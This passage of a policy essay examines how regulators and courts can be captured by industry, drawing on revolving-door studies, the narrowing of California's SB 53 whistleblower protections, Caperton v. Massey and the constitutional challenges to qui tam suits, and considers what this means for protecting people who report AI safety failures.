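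Those figures cover only the top jobs, and many officials leave for law firms instead. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that over five years former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent outside clients before the agency, some within days of leaving. POGO, the watchdog group that counted the notices, says in *Revolving Regulators* that in the vast majority, the former employees stated that they had not worked on the matter in question. But it adds that the SEC's inspector general had found cases in which the revolving door appeared to help companies avoid enforcement, including one involving Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme.

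The best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners who left granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that went on to hire them. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same postcode, where they might have hoped for a job.

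The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners could not choose strong applications from firms they liked. The favouritism was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone made an explicit bargain, because a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern.

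Studies of other officials suggest the opposite. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases over false accounting. Overall, the hope of a private job seemed to make the lawyers more aggressive, as if they were advertising their skill. But there were signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending law firm employed more former SEC lawyers. Hayes replied in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (2015) that the study's limitations were too great for meaningful conclusions. But *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) also found stricter enforcement among senior federal regulators who had moved between the public and private sectors.

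The two kinds of job may explain the difference. A law firm that defends companies in court wants people who can win hard cases, and it can identify them by how they perform at trial. A patent firm benefits directly from a generous examiner, and hardly anyone checks the examiner's decisions. A government evaluator of AI models would probably be more like the examiner, since the work is technical and mostly confidential, and the most likely future employers are the companies whose models the evaluator reviews.

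Some officials plan for a private career. Some American limits on what former officials may do apply only above a certain salary. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found salaries bunched just below that level, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some people seem to have given up a pay rise to avoid the limits.

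### Knowledge and budgets

An agency can also drift towards an industry's view when no one at the agency wants a job in that industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that fast innovation, secrecy and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture. It says policymakers know they lack expertise, so they ask the people who have it, most of whom work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says capture need not be corrupt and often arises from ordinary contact between regulators and companies, and uses this as an argument against a central AI regulator. However, private evaluators who depend on the companies for access and fees would have the same problem.

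Companies can also influence an agency less directly, through its budget. Congress can cut its funds, change its powers or abolish it, and Laffont and Tirole note that a company can support the few politicians with the most influence over the agency. The company can also keep quiet about the agency's failings in return for being left alone. But agencies are short of money for many reasons, and one with no staff able to understand a safety report will fail to act on it whether or not a company lobbied for the cuts.

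### What would prove capture

Because so many failures look like capture, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of proof. On their definition, industry must repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, by its own "intent and action". Someone who alleges capture should therefore do the following:

- state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could contradict
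- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted deliberately to cause the shift, and effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it

An industry's benefiting from a rule does little to prove capture, since almost any rule benefits someone. Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, and Carpenter and Moss think this made later scholars careless. They give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, predicting that it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected.

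Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss some real cases because intent is hard to prove, particularly when the people who know about it would have to blow the whistle on their own lobbying. To meet the first requirement, Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket, an economics publication, measuring the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed. That works poorly for AI because Congress has passed few statutes on it.

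They also distinguish weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than none, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a new system. If a safety rule that should prevent $10 billion of harm prevents only $4 billion and costs $1 billion, the capture is weak, and the remedy is to repair the rule. People who find capture often recommend abolishing the regulation, but a company that has weakened a rule would welcome that.

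### Which whistleblowers the government helps

Officials can neglect good reports for reasons that have little to do with the accused company. Heese (2020) found that the Justice Department was more likely to join whistleblower suits over fraud against the government, and spent longer investigating them, when they had a better chance of victory and more money at stake. Heese attributes this to the way the department measures its own performance.

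It may be good management, since the department has a limited number of lawyers. But the effect on a whistleblower with a difficult case resembles capture, and Heese found that whistleblowers avoid courts and agencies where the department seldom joins cases. An official judged by money recovered would have little reason to use California's SB 53 to pursue a company for falsifying an AI safety test, since the law's maximum penalty is $1 million.

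The lawyers who bring tips to an agency may matter as much as the tips. Platt (2021) traced the careers of SEC enforcement lawyers and drew attention to a "non-revolving door", the lack of movement between the agency and the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors. He considers it possible evidence of capture, since staff who move only to and from the defence side might come to share its outlook.

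Platt has also criticised the SEC's reward programme for handing much of the agency's enforcement to private lawyers, some of them former officials. According to Schneier on Security's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement*, one practice led by Jordan Thomas, a former SEC assistant director, won about 20% of the programme's awards up to 2022. Staff with thousands of tips to read may look first at those from people they know, so an employee without a well-connected lawyer may wait longer.

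The more favourable explanation is that experienced lawyers choose good cases. They also earn money only when the SEC punishes somebody, so they have no reason to want a lenient agency. Schneier on Security raises the worse possibility that a firm could find a violation and then ask the company for a "kill fee" to drop the matter, but it gives no example. The law could deter such payments by making them a crime for both sides.

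### How SB 53's protections shrank

The fullest record of AI companies' influence on whistleblower law comes from California. Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, director or officer. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees responsible for critical safety risks. The amendments and earlier changes also cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a reference to outside audits. A separate change exempted catastrophic harm caused by lawful federal government activity, two months after the Pentagon announced partnerships with four AI companies.

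Nobody has said publicly who asked for which change. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson declined to name those involved. A legislative committee released letters sent to other committees but no communications with Wiener, citing an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the law.

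The case for capture is fairly good but incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, which is a reasonable statement of the public interest. The final text moved away from that recommendation and toward what companies wanted. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a safety group that co-sponsored the bill, says companies pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. No one has published evidence linking their requests to the new wording.

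The innocent explanation is also strong. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, after 165 opponents campaigned against it. Narrowing the new bill would protect more people if it avoided another veto. Gandhi himself defended the compromise, arguing that if too many employees were protected, some might use their status unfairly. If companies did cause the change, the result is weak capture, since the law still gives some employees protection they lacked before.

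The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The Public Press reports that the super PAC and OpenAI urged New York's governor to bring the state's RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53, and that she sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with wording taken largely from the California law. The sponsors resisted and kept stronger provisions on liability. A company that has weakened one state's law can then use consistency as an argument in the next, although one can defend the governor's draft as sparing companies two sets of rules.

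### The federal order and the FTC

In December 2025 President Trump ordered several federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and threatened to withhold broadband funds from states with such laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration wanted one national framework to keep pace with China. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws.

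The order gave AI companies much of what their lobbyists wanted, without a vote in Congress. Proving capture would take records of who asked for the order, such as drafts or meeting notes. The administration's explanation is plausible, because complying with 50 different state laws would cost companies money and be hardest for small ones. Less than three months later, the same president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, which fits badly with capture by the whole industry. It fits better with influence by some companies at the expense of others, which Stigler would have expected, or with a president pursuing his own aims.

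The order also named the FTC, which enforces consumer-protection law, among the agencies that should challenge state rules. By the summer of 2026 the FTC was itself investigating AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

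An agency controlled by the industry would be unlikely to open such an inquiry, and the Commission is using powers it has long held. But the president had dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and Anthropic was in open conflict with his administration, so the inquiry could be a way to punish the company for its opinions. The Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, which makes that motive less likely but does not rule it out. Evidence on whether companies with similar safety records face similar demands would help.

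*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes the inverse of capture, in which the regulator itself becomes a threat, and notes that proposals for governing AI seldom address it. A potential whistleblower with an accurate report of a safety failure may withhold it for fear that officials will use it to settle a political score, and the company's lawyers will certainly accuse the officials of doing so.

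### Making agencies harder to capture

Sending the same report to several authorities makes it more expensive to suppress. In the inspector example, if three separate offices each had the proof, the company would have to buy off all of them, so a reward of $2 million for each would deter it as effectively as $6 million for one. Using several offices also guards against incompetence. If each office has an independent 40% chance of ignoring a good report, the chance that all three ignore it is about 6%.

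If one president controls all three, though, the chance may stay close to 40%. A useful list would therefore include a federal agency, a state attorney general, a congressional committee of either party and perhaps a foreign regulator. Overriding state AI laws could remove some of these recipients or leave them with nothing to enforce. But with a long list, a company may face several investigations of one event, and the report is more likely to reach a hostile official.

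An authority on the list also needs the power to act. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is only $10,000 per violation.

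Private suits let a whistleblower continue a case after an agency declines to join it. Heese found that companies improved their internal controls and made their boards more independent after the Justice Department joined a case, but he found no effect on companies when whistleblowers sued alone. The department tends to decline weaker cases, so a strong case might still affect companies without its help. Even so, private suits look like a poor substitute for a working agency, and SB 53 doesn't allow them for breaches of its safety rules.

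Deadlines work best when missing one has a consequence. Judges routinely extend the 60-day seal on False Claims Act suits, so it puts little pressure on the government. The 120-day limit on the Office of Special Counsel has more force, because once it passes the employee can go to another tribunal. Under a similar rule for safety reports, an unanswered report could go automatically to a second authority. An agency could still meet the deadline with a form letter, so the rule would also have to require it to give reasons.

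Current federal law mostly restricts how former officials may represent clients before the government, for example with a lifetime ban on switching sides in the same case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*. Tighter limits on later employment may deter fewer people from government work than critics fear. Using Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao's model, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* estimates that tightening the limits would shrink the supply of people willing to work for the government by only 0.14%, while removing them would raise regulators' leniency by almost 3%.

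That average may not describe the people an AI regulator most needs. Only a few thousand people can evaluate a frontier model properly, and many might refuse a government job that barred them from the industry for two years afterwards. Tabakovic and Wollmann make a similar point about patent examiners, and add that the prospect of a private job may make officials work harder. An agency could pay evaluators more in return for a longer ban. It could also limit the favors evaluators can do for companies. If every new model had to wait 60 days before release and no official could shorten the wait, a company would gain nothing by befriending one. However, harmless models would wait as long as dangerous ones.

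*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also recommends disclosing private meetings between officials and companies, which in California would have answered many of the questions that Wiener's office would not. An enforcement agency could also publish its reasons for not acting on a report. After a delay, and with names and trade secrets removed, it could release each decision, stating what the report alleged, what staff checked and why they stopped. Researchers could then see whether the agency dropped cases more often against companies that had hired its former staff. From 2027 California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports under SB 53, but the office need not explain why it did not act on a report. Since 1985 American courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so even a bad explanation would be hard to challenge.

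## How courts can be influenced, and how to tell

Judges ultimately decide how most protections for whistleblowers and rival firms apply. They rule on whether a dismissal was retaliation, whether a private person can continue a suit on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit), whether a company can sue the competitor that hired its staff, and whether the government has broken the law. An employee considering whether to report misconduct therefore has to trust the courts as well as the agency that receives the report.

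### A coal company and a judge's election

In August 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his mining companies for fraud and for interfering with their contracts. Massey's appeal would go to the state's highest court, whose five justices are elected. Before the appeal reached the court, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, set out to replace one of the justices with a lawyer named Brent Benjamin.

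The Supreme Court's opinion in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009, on Justia) lists what Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent to help elect Brent Benjamin to West Virginia's highest court. He gave Benjamin's campaign the legal maximum of $1,000, gave almost $2.5 million to a group campaigning against the sitting justice, and spent just over $500,000 on mailings and advertisements. The $3 million total was more than all Benjamin's other supporters spent together. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote.

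In November 2007 the court overturned the $50 million verdict by three votes to two. Benjamin was in the majority, having refused to step aside. Photographs then appeared showing another justice in the majority on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera. That justice withdrew, as did a dissenter who had criticised Blankenship, but Benjamin stayed and chose the two replacements. The court again ruled for Massey by three votes to two. Financially, the $3 million was worth spending if it raised the chance of escaping a $50 million verdict by more than six percentage points.

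In June 2009 the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Benjamin should have stepped aside. Nobody had alleged a bargain. Justice Anthony Kennedy asked whether the risk of bias was too high, not whether Benjamin was actually biased. He considered the size of Blankenship's spending compared with everyone else's, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing just before the appeal. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that other judges would not know how to apply such a vague standard.

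West Virginia's court then heard the case a third time, without Benjamin and with only one justice who had heard it before. It ruled for Massey again, by four votes to one, Dickerson reports in *Caperton-Massey saga*. The majority held, as the court had in 2007, that a contract clause required Caperton to sue in Virginia.

Influence over judges is hard to recognise mainly because a ruling that suits a powerful party may be sound law, even if that party had improper influence over the judge who made it. Blankenship spent $3 million to put a judge on the court, but four other judges later voted the same way when that judge did not take part.

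### Appointments, shares and the choice of court

Elected judges may fear voters as well as feel grateful to donors. According to Oxford University Press material on the Caperton case, the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously ruled in 2009 that the state must allow same-sex marriage, and all three justices who faced a retention vote the next year lost their seats.

American federal judges serve for life, so the best opportunity to influence them is when a president chooses them. This influence is hard to measure in the United States, but Pakistan transferred the power to choose new judges from the president to judges. Mehmood (2020), in *Judicial Independence and Development*, found that rulings in favour of the government then fell significantly. To separate the reform's effect from that of other changes, he used the fact that judges must retire at a fixed age, so some seats opened sooner than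 others. In *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges* (2021), he estimated that the old system had led the government to seize extra land worth 0.14% of national income a year.

Pakistani governments also gave some judges expensive houses. Mehmood and Ali (2024), in *Judicial Capture*, found that judges ruled for the government more often after receiving one. Ali (2025) puts the increase at 50% and reports that the judges also decided 30% fewer cases on their merits. The houses cost the government 0.03% of national income in total and let it take additional land worth 0.2% of national income, nearly seven times as much, in a single year.

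American judges may own shares, but federal law forbids them to hear a case if they, their spouse or a child living at home owns even one share in a party. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had broken this rule in 685 cases since 2010. Many of them blamed clerical mistakes.

A litigant can also look for a sympathetic judge. In some American districts, one judge hears nearly every case filed in a given town. In 2021 one judge in Waco, Texas, received nearly a quarter of the country's new patent cases because patent owners liked how he ran them. The following year his chief judge began dividing new patent cases filed there among a dozen judges.

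Companies can avoid judges by requiring employees to agree to private arbitration. Arbitrators depend on future appointments, and a large employer is much more likely than a dismissed employee to need an arbitrator again. Alexander Colvin, who studied nearly 4,000 employment arbitrations, reported in 2011 that employees won about 21%, and did worse when the arbitrator had handled the same employer's cases before. This pattern could also arise if large employers settle their weak cases early.

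### Economics lessons for judges

From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week course at a beachside hotel. It paid the judges' expenses and invited their families. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. Henry Manne, the founder, recalled writing to eleven major companies and stressing the course's potential importance for antitrust law. Within a few weeks ten had each paid $10,000, and the eleventh paid soon after.

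By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended the course, including many appointed by Democratic presidents. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended at another time. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so these judges heard similar cases. For years the course had more applicants than places and took judges in order of application, so chance partly decided when each one attended.

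After the course, appeals judges voted against labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and their sentences grew by roughly 20%. Judges also used more economic language in their opinions, though this effect faded.

Some of the judges were apparently already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so the course may have strengthened a change that was under way. The result for agencies also disappears when courts and years with more cases get more weight. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on antitrust rulings, the subject Manne had emphasised to his donors, although they had only about 100 such cases.

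The labour agencies in the study included the Labor Department, which would receive retaliation complaints under the federal AI whistleblower bill. Judges who are more willing to overrule the department could overturn more of its decisions in favour of whistleblowers, though the study did not look at such cases separately.

It is hard to call the course corrupt, since its teachers included Paul Samuelson, a liberal, as well as Milton Friedman, and they taught ordinary economics. A judge who learns something and changes their mind is doing their job. But employees and environmental groups had no equally popular course for judges, and Ash and colleagues leave open whether the new rulings were better law.

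### Signs of influence

Three signs can justify suspicion: a judge departs from precedent, a judge has a financial tie to one side, or the result depends on which judge hears the case. None is enough alone, because judges sometimes have good reasons to depart from precedent, and the final ruling in the Caperton case shows that a judge with a scandalous tie can reach the same result as judges without one.

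When cases are assigned to judges at random, researchers can study how much the outcome depends on the judge. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) used this approach in Brazilian small-claims courts, examining how often politicians won before each of 514 judges. The researchers had expected judges to favour politicians, because politicians control some of the judges' benefits. They found no such favouritism, and suspected that some judges ruled against politicians as a warning.

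But judges differ a lot even when nobody is influencing them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites studies in which judges treated similar bail cases very differently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judging, argues that much of this variation comes from differences in values. Stricter judges are willing to jail more people who would not have offended in order to release fewer who would. The review adds that ideology can distort how judges read evidence and precedent.

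A better test of influence is whether a judge treats one party differently from similar parties. A judge who sides with employers in 80% of all retaliation cases probably has a view about employment law. But if a judge sides with one AI company in 80% of its cases and with other employers in 50%, the difference needs an explanation, particularly if it began after a gift or a campaign donation.

A few rulings in a company's favour are weak evidence that it has influenced the judge. Suppose an AI company has influence over one judge in 20. The judges it influences rule for it 90% of the time, and the others 60% of the time because it has good lawyers. After one ruling in its favour, the chance that the judge is under its influence rises from 5% to about 7%. After ten in a row from the same judge, it is about 75%. But hardly any judge will hear ten cases about one AI company, so people will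 have to rely on financial records and on how other judges decide the same question.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

We can try these tests on the most important recent ruling against whistleblowers. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer in Florida in 2019, alleging that it had given Medicare false diagnosis codes. The Justice Department declined to join. In February 2024 the defendants argued that the law letting her sue on the government's behalf was unconstitutional.

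Supreme Court justices had invited the argument. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a dissent that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in a suitable case, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) recounts. Three clauses in Article II of the Constitution are at issue:

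- The Appointments Clause says how the government must appoint its "officers". An officer is someone who exercises significant authority and holds a continuing position established by law.
- The Vesting Clause gives the executive power to the president.
- The Take Care Clause makes the president responsible for seeing that people carry out the laws faithfully. Challengers say that the president cannot do this without controlling whoever enforces them.

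On 30 September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle accepted the Appointments Clause argument and dismissed Zafirov's suit. She reasoned that relators use the same kind of power as members of the Federal Election Commission, who are officers because they can sue to enforce the law. She also thought that an "office of relator" exists even when nobody fills it. No president had appointed Zafirov, so she could not hold that office.

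Three appeals judges unanimously overturned this on 1 September 2026. Their opinion, Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), compares a relator with a surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee in the 1870s. The Supreme Court had held that the surgeon was not an officer because he worked only when an applicant came to him. A relator's role likewise ends with the case, pays at most once, and cannot pass to someone else. An independent counsel, by contrast, receives public money, and a successor can take over partway through an investigation.

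The appeals judges did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and they sent the other two arguments back to Mizelle. The law firm Akerman (2026) notes that the issue of the president's control over relators dominated the hearing but barely appears in the decision.

Challengers say that relators decide whom to sue and what to argue, and that these decisions belong to the executive. Defenders answer that the government can have a relator's suit dismissed, and that the Supreme Court has told judges to allow this in "all but the most exceptional cases".

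Brook Jackson, for example, had worked for a company that ran some of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The government declined to join the suit, then later stepped in to end it, arguing that it lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal. Willett (2026) wrote in the court's opinion that the claims "remain the Government's to control". Government control is the best constitutional defence of qui tam suits, but it is also why Engstrom doubted that they protect against capture.

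Two other appeals could reopen the question. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Third Circuit heard Janssen's appeal against a $1.64 billion judgment, then sent the parties to a mediator. If they settle, the court will not rule. A similar appeal, *Taylor*, is before the Fifth Circuit, which upheld qui tam suits in 2001, though two of its judges have urged it to reconsider. As of September 2026, neither court had ruled.

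### Was the Florida judge under anyone's influence?

| Sign | West Virginia court, *Caperton* | Judge Mizelle, *Zafirov* |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from precedent | Disputed: a dissenter accused the majority of making "new law" | Yes, from four appeals courts, though none of them bound her |
| Financial tie | $3 million of campaign spending | None reported |
| Result under other judges | Same result without Benjamin | Other trial judges did not follow her, and the appeals court reversed her |

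The two cases show opposite patterns. Judge Mizelle's ruling did depend on who the judge was. Holland & Knight notes that she ruled against qui tam suits twice, and National Law Review's *The Battle Continues* reports that trial judges elsewhere did not follow her. But a sincerely held theory of presidential power explains this well. She had clerked for Justice Thomas, whose dissent set out the theory, and two other justices thought it worth considering.

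The defendants did not pick Mizelle either, because Zafirov had filed the suit before she became a judge. The ruling pleased companies that sell to the government, but the Justice Department has opposed it under both Biden and Trump. Two of the three judges who overturned it were, like Mizelle, Trump appointees. She was probably wrong about the Appointments Clause, but there is no good evidence that anyone influenced her improperly.

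### What would go if qui tam suits fell

Qui tam suits have nearly disappeared before. Congress sharply reduced relators' powers and rewards in 1943, and few suits were filed until it restored them in 1986, according to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*. Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments On Whether The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions* argues that the suits are unconstitutional, but concedes that they made up 71% of False Claims Act cases between 1986 and 2022 and recovered more than $50 billion.

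The Supreme Court might instead stop only the suits that the government declines to join. From 2009 to 2020, the government joined about 25% of suits, and roughly 90% of those settled, compared with 10% of the rest. Of every 100 suits, about 22 settled with the government's help and seven or eight without it. The narrower ruling would therefore remove about a quarter of settlements, including those in which a relator had proved a reluctant agency wrong.

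In that case, an engineer whose company sold a federal agency an AI system with a falsified safety test could still tip off the Justice Department, but could not sue if the department did nothing. Competitors such as Island Industries, which won its case over import duties, would also lose the right to sue. The SEC's programme would probably survive, since its whistleblowers supply information rather than sue for the government. So would state false-claims laws, because Article II does not apply to states.

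The same argument already threatens other private suits. In April 2026 the civil-rights group NAACP sued Elon Musk's xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company ran dozens of gas turbines for a data centre without permits. Mississippi's regulator says the company didn't need permits. In June the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the suit, partly because the Pentagon relies on xAI's model, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

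In October the judge ruled that the government could join the case but not end it on its own (Lotshaw 2026, *Judge Rejects DOJ Bid To End NAACP Suit Over XAI Pollution*). The government had already appealed to the Fifth Circuit in September, treating the delay as a refusal (The UnPopulist, *The DOJ Claims the Power to Kill Environmental Lawsuits by Private Citizens*). If the government wins the appeal, officials could protect a company they depend on from private lawsuits that enforce environmental law.

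### Which safeguards help

Assigning judges at random works well against a company that influences only a few of them. If it can count on 10% of judges, it has a 10% chance of drawing one at trial, and less than a 3% chance of drawing at least two on an appeals panel of three. Random assignment does much less about an outlook that many judges share. If 40% of judges hold it, about 35% of panels will have a majority who hold it.

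The weakness of recusal, a judge's withdrawal from a case, is that judges usually decide for themselves whether to withdraw. Benjamin refused three times. Letting another judge decide would be an easy improvement.

Recusal also depends on disclosure, since nobody can object to a tie they do not know about. After the Wall Street Journal's report, Congress required federal judges' financial reports to go online. Judges' attendance at sponsored courses should be disclosed online too. Ash and colleagues had to use freedom-of-information requests to find out when some judges had attended.

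Juries are hard to influence in advance because nobody knows who will serve. But appeals judges can overturn their verdicts, as they did with those won by Caperton and by Trevor Murray, the UBS researcher.

An appeals court took 23 months to correct Mizelle's ruling, a long time for an unemployed whistleblower to wait. Appeals panels nearly always have the final word, because the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of their decisions.

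Multiple jurisdictions make courts harder to influence and make any influence easier to notice. When two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, outsiders could compare the judges' reasoning. But multiple jurisdictions also let litigants look for a friendly court, so this check works best when each court assigns judges at random.

### What happened in Russia

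These safeguards assume that most judges are independent. In Russia, judges who resisted pressure could lose their jobs. Olga Kudeshkina, a Moscow judge, said publicly in 2003 that her court's president had pressed her over a criminal case. The authorities dismissed her the next year. The European Court of Human Rights later held that the dismissal had violated her freedom of expression.

Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser to an investment fund, told investigators in 2008 about a $230 million tax fraud in which he said officials had taken part. The police arrested him that November, and judges repeatedly extended his detention. He died in custody a year later. In 2013 a Moscow court posthumously convicted him of tax evasion. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2019 that the police had reasonable grounds to suspect him, but that Russia had failed to protect his life, mistreated him and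 tried him unfairly.

Rival firms fared badly too. Yukos, a large private oil company, competed with the state-owned Rosneft. Russian judges upheld enormous tax claims against Yukos, and in 2004 the government auctioned its main production business to an unknown company, which Rosneft bought within days. The European Court of Human Rights found that Yukos had not had a fair trial, but did not find that the government had used the tax case as a pretext to destroy it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that the government had meant to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded its main shareholders $50 billion.

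A competitor that sees this happen has good reason not to accuse a company with friends in government, while a company with such friends can use an accusation to take over a rival. For years Russians could at least appeal to the European Court of Human Rights, which judged all three cases. They can no longer do so for anything the state has done since September 2022, because the Council of Europe expelled Russia that year after its invasion of Ukraine.
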